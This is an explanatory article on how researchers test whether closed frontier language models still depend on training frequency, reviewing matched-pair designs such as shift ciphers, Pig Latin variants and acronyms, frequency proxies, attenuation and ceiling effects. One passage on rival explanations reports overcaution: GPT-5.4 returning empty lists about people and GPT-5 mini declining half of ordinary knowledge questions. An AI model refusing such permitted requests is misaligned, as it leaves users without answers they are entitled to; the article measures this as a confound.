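# Testing whether frontier language models remain shaped by training frequency when their training data is closed

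## Training frequency and why it is hidden in frontier models

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, the training corpus, adjusting it until it predicts that writing well. The *training frequency* of a word, number, fact or task is how often it occurs in the corpus, which can be millions of times, once or never. Language models tend to do better on common items than on rare ones. When the items are otherwise equally difficult, this difference in accuracy or effort is called a *frequency effect*.

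Anyone with access to a model's training text can look for frequency effects by counting how often items appear in it. Outsiders usually can't do this for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text. Outsiders can only test these models on common and rare items and compare the answers. How much this comparison can establish depends a good deal on how the models are built.

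### From next-word prediction to a finished model

The core of training is next-word prediction. The model receives the beginning of a passage and produces a probability for every word that might follow. For a sentence that starts "I wrote a", a good model gives "letter" or "book" a high probability and "waffle" a low one (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a long list of numbers that start out random. At each position in each passage, the training program compares the prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this word would get a higher probability next time. Generating text uses the same prediction step repeatedly. Each time, the model produces probabilities, and a program draws one word from them and adds it to the input.

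In practice the units are tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers measure the size of corpora in them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. All but the smallest have a vocabulary of about 250,000 distinct tokens.

A model that gives probabilities to single tokens also gives one to any whole text, by multiplication:

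P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

An everyday sentence has a far higher probability than the same words in scrambled order. The *output probability* of a task's correct answer is how likely that answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the task. For example, 30 has a higher output probability than 29 because it is more common in ordinary writing.

Language models learn to do tasks by predicting text because their training data contains many examples of tasks. Predicting the text after "In summary" gives practice at summarising, and predicting the number after "17 + 34 =" gives practice at arithmetic. So each kind of task has a training frequency too.

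Pre-training, which is next-word prediction over the main corpus, is only the first stage of training. The K2 Team pre-trained the largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then continued next-word prediction on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Next came *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team made five specialised copies of the model, for areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and trained each with reinforcement learning. Each copy attempted tasks, an automatic checker scored the results, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations of good behaviour.

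McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their analysis because they reasoned that next-word prediction takes up much more of the training and so probably shapes the model more. K2-Horizon's training is consistent with the claim about length, since its final fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, about a fiftieth as many as pre-training. But the length of a training stage is a weak guide to its influence. Reinforcement learning can train a model intensively on tasks that hardly occur on the web, and a count of web pages would badly understate how much practice the model has had at those tasks.

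Many current models also generate *reasoning tokens* before they answer, which let them work through unfamiliar problems in steps. The number of these tokens can serve as a measure of effort. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, this reasoning is always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has five levels of effort.

### Why repetition should leave a mark

The simplest argument that training frequency shapes a model is that training lowers the total prediction error over the whole corpus, and an item that occurs a million times counts a million times in that total. A model cannot store everything word for word. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, has about forty tokens of pre-training text for each of its parameters. Improving predictions on common material therefore lowers the total error more than making the same improvement on rare material.

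McCoy and colleagues make a more precise argument, which also covers tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. Treat the model as looking for the most probable output given an input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second is the output probability. In open-ended writing, many candidates fit, so a model naturally tends to produce the more common ones. In a deterministic task, such as decoding a shift cipher (a code that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet), only one candidate fits. The first factor should then be zero for every wrong answer, so the second should make no difference.

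It makes a difference because a trained network's estimates are never exact. Suppose the correct answer is an odd sentence, and a familiar sentence differs from it by one word. Say the model's estimate of fit is 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.01 for the familiar one, while the familiar one is a thousand times more probable as text. The products are 0.9 and 10 in relative terms, and the wrong answer wins. Now let the model have had far more practice at the task, so that its estimate of fit for the wrong sentence drops to 0.0001. The products become 0.9 and 0.1, and the correct answer wins. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the paper.)

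Accuracy should therefore be lower when the correct answer is improbable as text. It should also be lower on rare tasks, even when they are no more complicated than common ones, because fewer examples make the estimates of fit noisier. How common the input is should matter less, because networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. The exception is a question like a person's date of birth. The date can't be derived from the name, so the model must have been trained on that particular fact.

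McCoy and colleagues argue that rare items are harder for language models, not that models cannot handle them. They would expect almost any system that learns statistically to do better on frequent tasks, including systems not trained on next-word prediction. Post-training therefore would not obviously remove the effect, since it may only change which tasks are frequent.

The argument does not establish how large the effect of frequency is. In the example above, the bias towards familiar text remained in the second case but was too weak to change the answer. A sufficiently good model could still depend on frequency without making errors as a result. Only measurement can show whether the frontier models of 2026 have reached that point.

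### Counting in open corpora

Researchers first measured the effect of training frequency in models whose training data was public. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model's chance of answering a trivia question correctly depends on how many training documents contain the fact. They ran entity-linking software, which matches mentions of people, places and things to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

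The count is rough, since only a third of the 300 matched documents the researchers sampled contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still rose clearly with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents matched and more than 55% when 10,000 did. How often either name appeared on its own explained much less, and it did not track accuracy at all among questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

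Models might do worse on questions about obscure things simply because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the source text in front of them, so this rules out difficulty in reading and is only weak evidence about difficulty in recall. A retraining experiment is better evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public web corpus. They then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had had few, where it was already poor. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which could explain a little of the drop but hardly why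 it was concentrated in the questions that had lost the most documents.

These results come from older models that answered immediately after four sample questions, with no reasoning tokens. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on rare facts, but a line fitted to one model family from 2022 cannot support claims about models with different data and training. Even then, giving a model the right Wikipedia paragraph removed its weakness on rare questions. The study still shows that training frequency affected recall in models where researchers could measure it.

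In the same paper, Kandpal and colleagues also studied GPT-3, whose training corpus OpenAI had not released. They took their counts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of part of that corpus, and scaled them up. A public count that stands in for the unknown training frequency is a *frequency proxy*. The GPT-3 curves looked like the paper's other curves, but Kandpal and colleagues put them in an appendix with a warning about the guesswork involved. There was some reason to trust the proxy. Across the five public corpora in the study, the rank correlations between document counts were between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that was common in one corpus was nearly always common in the others.

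That agreement may not carry over to current corpora. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data are synthetic text generated by other models, often as worked solutions or rewritten passages. Nobody can determine the frequencies in such text by counting web pages.

### Three levels of access

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases. Open models allow the most checking because their developers release both the weights (the trained parameters) and the training text. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports on a current example, K2-Horizon, which the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released in September 2026 in six sizes, up to 375 billion parameters, in deliberate contrast to the industry's growing secrecy. A researcher can count how often an item appears in the pre-training data, test the model on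 it, and inspect the model's internal activity at 380 saved points across the family's training. For the later training stages, the researcher may first have to regenerate the data with the K2 Team's programs.

Other groups release their data too. The Swiss AI Initiative does so for the models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small models that the American institute Ai2 has just published for studying how language models learn, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Open models no longer have to be small, although small ones are still much cheaper to experiment on.

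Open-weight models come without the training text. The largest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). It is close to the frontier, and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. With the weights, researchers can compute the probability the model gives to any text and record what happens inside it, but they cannot count how often something appeared in the training text. Press reports and companies often call such models "open source", which hides the fact that this text is missing.

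Outsiders can see only the answers that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models give. The EU's AI Act has made a little more information public by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the template for this summary as a minimal baseline. Enforcement began in August 2026.

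These summaries are of almost no use for frequency research. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the size of the text corpus only as "More than 10 trillions tokens", the highest of three ranges. It lists sources including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed and private datasets, users' conversations, synthetic text and printed works, but does not indicate how much came from each. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades such summaries, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers do not even give the version of Common Crawl they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled. AIAL's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives GPT-6 Astra a D+ for usefulness and Apertus 1.5 an A+.

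Better summaries of the training data would still not reveal training frequency, because developers filter web text, change the proportions of their sources and add synthetic material. Even a researcher who knew the exact crawl would know only part of what went into the model, and not how often each text appeared in training.

### Two questions

Because the training data is closed, the first question is whether a frontier model's answers alone can show that it still depends on training frequency. A gap in accuracy between common and rare items would be evidence that it does, provided the items are equally difficult and the frequency proxy is sound. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because a model can depend on frequency without making mistakes.

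The second question is whether such answers can confirm what researchers have found inside small models. A model's *representation* of a word, number or fact is the pattern of internal activity that carries information about it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) linked training frequency to one simple kind of representation, the linear relational embedding, in models with at most 7 billion parameters. The method requires the model's weights. Researchers could apply it to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but for GPT-6 Astra they would have to infer the representations from the answers, and models with quite different internal workings can give the same answers.

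## How to test for frequency effects without the training data

To test for a frequency effect when the training data is closed, a researcher has to estimate how common each item is, rule out other reasons the rare items might be harder, and use enough items to distinguish a real gap from chance.

### Matched pairs

Tests usually start with a task that has a fixed procedure and one detail that can vary. For example, sorting words alphabetically takes the same comparisons as sorting them in reverse, but people write about alphabetical order far more often. These two tasks form a *matched pair* because they share a procedure but differ in how common they are.

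McCoy and colleagues built seven pairs of this kind to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023. In one, the model forms an acronym from the first letters of a list of words (common) or from the second letters (rare). In another, it applies either the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, (9/5)x + 32, or (7/5)x + 31, which has no everyday use. They also invented Boar Etruscan, a rare variant of the children's word game Pig Latin that adds "-uv" to each word instead of "-ay". An invented variant has a frequency of zero until the paper comes out, so nobody has to estimate it. After that, the variant is on the web and later models may train on it.

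A pair is useful only if its two items differ in little besides frequency. Length matters because every extra word is another chance for an error. A model that gets 99% of words right will get a ten-word answer right about 90% of the time and a twenty-word answer about 82% of the time. Tokenization matters because a rare word often splits into more tokens than a common word of the same length. Output probability matters because a model with low confidence in its answer tends to produce common text.

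To handle these differences, McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site and used a small language model to replace some of the words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of the altered sentences to make a third set, which was even less probable but the same length. When they compared shift ciphers, they used the same 100 ordinary sentences as the answers for every cipher, so output probability could not explain any gap between them.

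Researchers can't always match both the question and the answer, because two different formulas give different results for the same number. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran the formula test twice, once with the same inputs and once with the same outputs, and the models scored much higher on the temperature formula both times. Researchers also have to redo token matching for each tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, but a test of another company's model would need new sentences. If a company keeps its tokenizer private, researchers can match only letters and words.

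Regression can adjust for the differences that remain. A typical model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(frequency) + c × length + d × log(output probability)

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a correct answer, and the slope b is the frequency effect with length and output probability held constant. For a matched pair, a label for "common" or "rare" takes the place of log frequency. Since closed models rarely reveal their probabilities, McCoy and colleagues estimated output probability with GPT-2, an older model whose weights are public.

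Adjustment works only if the factors vary separately. In one task, the models had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The probabilities of the question and the answer were so closely correlated that the regression could not separate their effects. The team could attribute most of the effect to the answer's probability only after writing four versions of the task, some with the grammatical sentence as the question and others with it as the answer.

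A regression that holds output probability constant may also remove part of the frequency effect it is meant to isolate, because the probability of a text depends partly on how common its words are. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small open model. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, is meant to measure how unexpected the word is. Its correlation with metaphor novelty peaked at 0.62 early in training, probably when the model had learned little beyond which words are common, and then fell to 0.46. The correlation between novelty and a plain count of the words in the training text stayed at about 0.63 throughout. The slope is therefore worth reporting both with and without the adjustment for output probability.

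A good design also includes a pair of tasks that are about equally common. Producing a list backwards might be harder than producing it forwards, regardless of the training data. McCoy and colleagues checked this by having the models sort numbers as well as words, since ascending and descending order are both common. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, compared with 80% on alphabetical order and 32% on reverse alphabetical order. So reversing a list is not hard in itself, though reversing the alphabet could still be.

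### Frequency proxies and their faults

McCoy and colleagues took their frequencies from public corpora, mainly C4. Texts in a corpus aren't labeled with the tasks they illustrate, so the team counted phrases that refer to the tasks. For example, "in alphabetical order" occurs about 95,000 times in C4 and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times. Someone has to read the search results to remove false matches, since a search for rot-2, the cipher with a shift of two, also finds a gene called ROT2. Using these counts also means assuming that people name a task about as often as they give examples of it, which is wrong for defaults such as ascending order. Descending order comes up in C4 one and a half times as often, probably because people who list numbers in ascending order seldom say so.

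The choice of corpus for counting words also matters. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on models of the same size, 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different public corpus. Nearly every word in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, occurred at least once in each corpus. But words that were rare in C4 made up 3.35% of the test's text, while words that were rare in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, made up only 1.84%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 74% on the test, and the one trained on C4 scored 61%. The corpora also differ in quality, so word frequency may not explain the whole difference in scores. Still, a researcher who counts words in C4 will misjudge which ones are rare for a model whose training data is more like FineWeb-Edu.

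Longer items need a rule for turning many word counts into one number. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a study of language models as judges of other models' answers, takes its counts from FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus, and FineWeb's multilingual successor. It ignores the 200 most frequent tokens in each language and scores a text by its rarest remaining word. The rule is simple, but a single unusual surname can make an ordinary request look obscure. To count facts, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses much the same method as Kandpal and colleagues, but requires both of a fact's entities to appear in the same sentence.

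Other proxies count something other than words. For programming languages, researchers can use the number of public code repositories, which shows how much code people have shared but not how much of it a company used for training. For people, places and works of art, they often use Wikipedia page views, which measure readers' interest and can jump after a news story that adds little text. Another common proxy is the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) divided a sample of 10,000 entities this way: 62% had fewer than 20 statements, 33% had between 20 and 49, and 5% had 50 or more. But Wikidata covers cultures and languages unevenly, so an entity with few statements may be well known outside the English-speaking world.

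Even when combined, proxies predict models' scores only moderately well. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven of them, including page views, statements, article length and links from other sites, with weights chosen to predict how well 34 language models answered questions about each entity. It then added an estimate of how hard each question was. On held-out questions, the rank correlation between estimated difficulty and the models' scores was only −0.40. Some of the shortfall comes from scoring, since each question was worth just three points. Even so, the proxies left most of the variation in scores unexplained.

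*Adam's Law* (2026) tries to estimate word frequencies in the hidden data more closely by having the closed model continue many short texts, counting the words in its output, and using those counts to correct counts from online sources. This could pick up material that never appeared on the public web. But post-training changes how a model writes, so its output is a distorted sample of the text it learned from. It is also somewhat circular to estimate frequency from a model's behaviour and then use the estimate to explain that behaviour.

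### Web hits and GPT-4's memory for books

Another proxy is the number of search results for an exact phrase. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested it on a closed model, GPT-4, in *Speak, Memory*. They wanted to know which books it had memorised, and whether these were the books with the most copies and quotations on the web. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. They blanked out the name and asked the model to supply it.

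This solves the problem of equal difficulty because the passages contain almost no clues to the missing name. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would score 0.6%. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter novel. It averaged 24% for novels published before 1923 and 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

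To measure each book's presence on the web, the team took a ten-word string from each of ten passages and searched for exact matches in Google, Bing and two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. For books published before 1928, which are out of copyright in the United States, the rank correlation between hits and GPT-4's accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.84. For later books it was between 0.21 and 0.41. The Pile was the best of the four proxies for the older books and the worst for the newer ones, so a proxy that works for one kind of item may not work for another. Chang and colleagues partly attribute the weaker correlation to the smaller number of copies online. Another likely reason is that GPT-4 got only 2% or 3% of names right for many of the newer books, which leaves little variation for any proxy to explain.

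The correlation does not show that web copies caused the memorisation. Chang and colleagues suspected that popularity explains both, since a widely read novel also turns up in more book collections and more academic articles. This matters little for estimating training frequency, because any of those texts could have entered the training data, but it is less certain what is being counted. A model might recognise Wonderland from its scenery and guess "Alice" without having memorised the passage.

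Familiarity with a book also affected a task that looks like reasoning. When GPT-4 estimated a book's first publication year from a passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the best-memorised tenth of the books and 14.5 years for the least-memorised tenth. A test of historical judgement that used only famous novels would not have shown this difference.

### How a noisy proxy weakens the slope

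Suppose that the logarithm of the proxy equals the logarithm of the true frequency, f, plus a random error, e. A regression on the proxy then gives a slope that is too shallow:

measured slope = true slope × Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(e))

If the variance of the error is half the variance of true log frequency, the factor is 1/1.5, and the slope falls to two thirds of its true value. A real gain of 0.6 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in frequency would come out as 0.4. The formula is exact for straight-line regression and approximate for log-odds. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. It happens because some items at the top and bottom of a noisy ranking are there by chance, so the two ends differ less in true frequency than in measured frequency.

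Choosing items with more widely spaced frequencies brings the measured slope closer to the true one, whereas testing more items only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. If the researcher doubles the spread of true log frequencies and the proxy's error stays the same, the measured slope rises from 67% to 89% of the true one. This is a good reason to prefer pairs like the two word orders, where a proxy that is wrong by a factor of five would still rank the variants correctly.

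Comparing two proxies gives a rough idea of how noisy they are. If each had independent errors of the size assumed above, they would correlate at only 0.67. The public corpora that Kandpal and colleagues compared agreed far more closely, which suggests much less noise. But public corpora largely come from the same web pages and have the same gaps. These shared errors don't lower the correlation between the corpora, even though they make all of them differ from a company's private data.

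If the errors in a frequency proxy are random, they flatten the measured slope (attenuation). This makes a positive finding more convincing, since the true effect should be larger than the measured one. But if the proxy measures fame, and fame also improves accuracy through something other than training frequency, such as extra post-training on famous subjects, the measured slope can be too steep.

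### Why high accuracy hides the effect

Even with exact frequencies, the accuracy gap between common and rare items is hard to see when a model makes almost no mistakes. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are one unit higher for common items than for rare ones, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If accuracy is 50% on the rare items, it is 73% on the common ones. If it is 99% on the rare items, it is only 99.6% on the common ones. This *ceiling effect* shrinks the gap from 23 percentage points to about 0.6, even though the effect of frequency on the log-odds is the same.

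The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of items needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants correspond to 80% power and a 5% significance level. Such a test detects a real gap of the given size four times out of five, and when there is no gap, it wrongly finds one one time in twenty. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an effect that a noisy proxy has reduced to two thirds of its true size.

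| Accuracy on rare items | Accuracy on common items | Items per group, exact frequencies | Items per group, noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 66 | about 144 |
| 90% | 96% | about 270 | about 520 |
| 99% | 99.6% | about 2,700 | about 5,000 |

These figures assume two independent groups, and using the same sentences in both conditions usually lowers them somewhat. McCoy and colleagues' sets of 100 sentences were large enough for GPT-4 in 2023. On sets of that size, a model with 99% accuracy would make about one error on the rare variant and probably none on the common one.

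Errors in the researcher's answer key can also distort the comparison. With 2,700 items per group and accuracy around 99%, the model makes about 27 errors on rare items and 10 on common ones. If one answer in 200 in the key is wrong, the key will produce more apparent errors on the common items than the model does. It is usually better to make the items harder, for example by using longer lists or allowing less reasoning, so that the model makes more mistakes in both groups. The task can be artificial as long as it is the same for common and rare items. Another option is to measure effort instead of accuracy by counting reasoning tokens.

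The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. GPT-3.5 almost always failed to encode sentences in a shift cipher, so it scored nearly the same on the common and rare ciphers, and the comparison doesn't show whether frequency affects it.

### Rival explanations for a gap

A large, well-measured gap can still have causes other than training frequency. The main candidates are intrinsic difficulty, output probability, exposure during post-training and synthetic training data.

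Intrinsic difficulty is hardest to exclude when the rare items are whole systems instead of small variants. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set frontier models the same 80 programming problems in mainstream languages and in five obscure ones. All the languages can express any algorithm, so every problem has a solution in each of them, but the solutions are not equally easy to write. The inventors of the obscure languages made them awkward on purpose, and programs in one of them, Whitespace, consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open research questions, so difficulty alone should not make them fail almost everywhere. But skill at mathematics is weak evidence about how hard it is to write a long program in invisible characters. They accept that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment,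 such as varying how much of an invented language of matched complexity appears in the training data. Only someone who trains the model can vary that amount.

Someone without access to the training data can look for pairs of tasks in which the rarer variant is, if anything, simpler. In a shift cipher, decoding the rarer shift of two takes less counting than decoding a shift of 13, so if a model does better on 13, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

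A model can do worse on the rare variant of a task because the answers to that variant are less probable text. This gap would still come from the training text, but it would reflect how common the answers are, not how often the task appeared. Using the same answers for both variants removes this explanation.

Post-training complicates these tests because the items that are common on the web are often the ones companies also train on most. Sharma and Chopra point out that obscure programming languages have almost no commercial value, so developers have little reason to include them in post-training. Their models therefore lack both pre-training and post-training exposure to these languages, and we cannot tell from repository counts which matters more. Separating the two would require tasks that are common online but commercially useless, or rare online but heavily practised in post-training.

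Post-training also affects whether a model answers at all. Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 to list everything it knew about 100 people, and it returned an empty list for 32 of them. It did so for at most 16 in 100 subjects of any other kind. The facts it did give about people were about as accurate as usual, so they suspect the empty lists reflect deliberate caution, possibly from safety training, rather than missing knowledge. In the tests by Robertson and colleagues, GPT-4.1 declined 0.3% of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined 50%. If a model declines more often when the subject is obscure, a simple accuracy score will show a frequency effect even where the model could have answered. Giving credit for declining, as Robertson and colleagues did with one point out of three, makes the gap between obscure and well-known subjects look smaller. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately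 is safer.

Synthetic data can make a task common in training even if it is rare on the web. A developer who notices that a model is bad at reverse alphabetical order can generate a million examples overnight without changing how often the phrase appears online. If the gap between reverse and ordinary alphabetical order then disappears, the model may still depend on frequency, because the task is no longer rare in its training data. New test items reduce this problem because nobody can have generated examples of a variant that did not yet exist, although training on similar tasks may still help. Sharma and Chopra planned to add private problems to their benchmark every six months from November 2026, because the next generation of models could be trained on each published set.

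## Common and rare versions of the same task

Researchers have used the shift cipher more than any other task to test whether language models do better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. The cipher has 25 versions, one for each number of places a letter can move, and all use the same procedure. Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores do not describe current frontier models. But the older models made enough mistakes for differences between common and rare versions to show.

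### One word in two ciphers

Encoding moves each letter n places forward, going back to A after Z, and decoding moves it n places back. With the letters numbered from 1 to 26, the rule for decoding is

original letter = coded letter − n (plus 26 if the result is below 1)

Under rot-13, "well" becomes "jryy". Decoding it moves each letter back 13 places, so J (letter 10) gives −3, which wraps around to 23, or W. R (18) gives 5, or E, and Y (25) gives 12, or L. Under rot-12, "well" becomes "iqxx", and decoding moves each letter back 12 places. I (9) again gives −3, or W, while Q (17) gives E and X (24) gives L. Anyone who can decode the first version can decode the second, which takes slightly less counting.

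People use these ciphers very unevenly. Members of online forums hide spoilers and puzzle hints in rot-13. Writers who explain ciphers tend to choose rot-1 because it is the simplest or rot-3 because Julius Caesar used it. To estimate the frequencies, McCoy and colleagues first searched C4 for coded words, but too many of the matches were not cipher text. One shift turns "stop" into "rsno", for example, which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They then counted documents that mention a cipher by name, and found rot-13 mentioned about 60 times as often as rot-2 and over 100 times as often as rot-12.

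### GPT-4 on all 25 shifts

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode the same 100 news sentences under every shift. Each prompt named the shift and gave an example sentence with its coded form. The models answered without working through the letters first.

| Cipher | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | 0% | 82% |
| rot-2 | 0% | 2% |
| rot-3 | 0% | 76% |
| rot-13 | 21% | 51% |
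| each of the other 21 | 0% | below 3% |

Rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13 are the most common shifts in C4. The size of the shift can't explain the higher scores on these three, because rot-2 would then score between rot-1 and rot-3. GPT-4 correctly decoded the rot-13 message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence in rot-12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

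Frequency in C4 predicts which shifts GPT-4 could decode, but not which of them it decoded best. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did worse on it than on rot-1 and rot-3, by margins too large to be chance with 100 sentences per shift. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4. Rot-13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in explanatory texts, so a corpus with more explanatory texts would change their order of frequency. Some documents may also be more useful for learning a shift than others, which a document count ignores. A tutorial usually prints a message next to its coded form, while someone hiding a spoiler in a forum post has no reason to include the translation. Rot-1 and rot-3 also need less counting, which later work found to matter.

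The 2024 journal version of McCoy and colleagues' study added Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Accuracy jumped at rot-13 for every model except Gemini 1.0, which failed throughout. Claude 3 Opus also did well on some rare shifts, so it probably had a more general method, but its accuracy still jumped at rot-13. The journal version compared rot-13 with rot-12 instead of rot-2, which is a stricter comparison because shifts of 12 and 13 should be almost equally hard by any measure of cipher difficulty. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus all did significantly better on rot-13.

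The team also tried OLMo, an open model and the only one in the study whose training text they could have searched. It scored 0% on most of the tasks, so it was too weak to test.

GPT-4 made different kinds of mistakes on rare shifts than on rot-13. A typical rot-13 answer was about three single-letter changes away from the correct sentence, while a typical rot-10 answer was about 68 away. Many of the rot-10 answers were famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The Bayesian argument predicts this, because if a model's estimate of fit is about equally poor for every candidate, the model will produce the most probable text. Some errors need a different explanation. In one rot-2 message, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced" into "This decryption was engineered", a less probable phrase. The word "decryption" probably came from the instructions, which were about ciphers.

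### Word games, formulas and lists

Rot-13 is an unusual case because it is a cipher with its own online custom, so it matters whether other tasks show the same pattern. Pig Latin allows a graded test because its versions differ in how common they are. Speakers move the opening consonants of a word to the end and add "-ay", so that "frog" becomes "ogfray", but they disagree about words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, McCoy and colleagues found 68 texts that add "-way" to such words (so "and" becomes "andway"), 46 that add "-ay" ("anday"), 26 that add "-yay" ("andyay"), 8 that add "-hay" ("andhay") and none that add "-say" ("andsay").

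GPT-4 encoded 42% of sentences correctly with the most common ending, but its accuracy fell to 23% among the rarer ones. The five versions differ by only about a letter in a minority of words. In some of its errors, GPT-4 used a more common ending than the one requested. For example, when told to use "-say", it correctly turned "of" into "ofsay" but turned "in" into "inay". The counts are small, but C4 gave the same order. In the journal version, the choice of ending significantly affected encoding in four of the five models, all except Llama 3.

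The choice of ending had much less effect on decoding, where it was significant only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. Another possible explanation is that the encoding test partly measures output probability, since a sentence full of words like "andsay" is less probable than one full of words like "andway". In decoding, the answers are the same English sentences whichever ending the question uses.

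Output probability may also explain some of the gap between Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan, an invented variant. GPT-4 correctly encoded 39% of sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. When McCoy and colleagues had the models decode sentences into English instead, all five still did better on Pig Latin, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4 and Llama 3. The regressions adjust for output probability using GPT-2's estimates, which may poorly approximate the probabilities GPT-4 assigns to made-up words.

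The acronym test avoids this difficulty because both versions have the same answers. GPT-4 got 76% right when joining the first letters of seven words and 3% when joining the second letters. For one list whose second letters spell "PARTIES", it gave "PLEEGET". All five models showed a large gap between the two versions. However, the second letter of a word may be harder to retrieve for a model that reads tokens rather than letters. GPT-4 spelled 999 of 1,000 words correctly in a separate test, so it has access to the letters, but spelling out a word is easier than picking out its second letter without writing the first.

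On the temperature formula, GPT-4 scored 33% when the inputs matched those for the rare formula and 44% when the outputs matched. It scored 0% on the rare formula both times. This may be because it had memorized pairs of Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures and could not calculate either formula. To check, McCoy and colleagues tested the temperature formula again using only inputs above 500 that did not end in zero, which excluded 99.8% of the temperature pairs in a sample of C4. GPT-4 still solved some of these. It did better when the prompt mentioned that the formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which suggests that the skill depends partly on a familiar context. Adding a sentence with no useful information also helped, but less. Part of the benefit therefore came from wording alone, so prompts should be as similar as possible when comparing common and rare tasks.

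All five models were also better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76% to 15%, a steeper drop than GPT-4's. McCoy and colleagues cite similar results from Wu and colleagues, who had models work out what Python code would do if list positions started at 1 instead of 0.

No single pair is conclusive, since each rare version might be harder for some reason other than its rarity. Frequency is the best explanation because the common version is easier across very different tasks, and because there is no such gap between ascending and descending numbers, which are about equally common.

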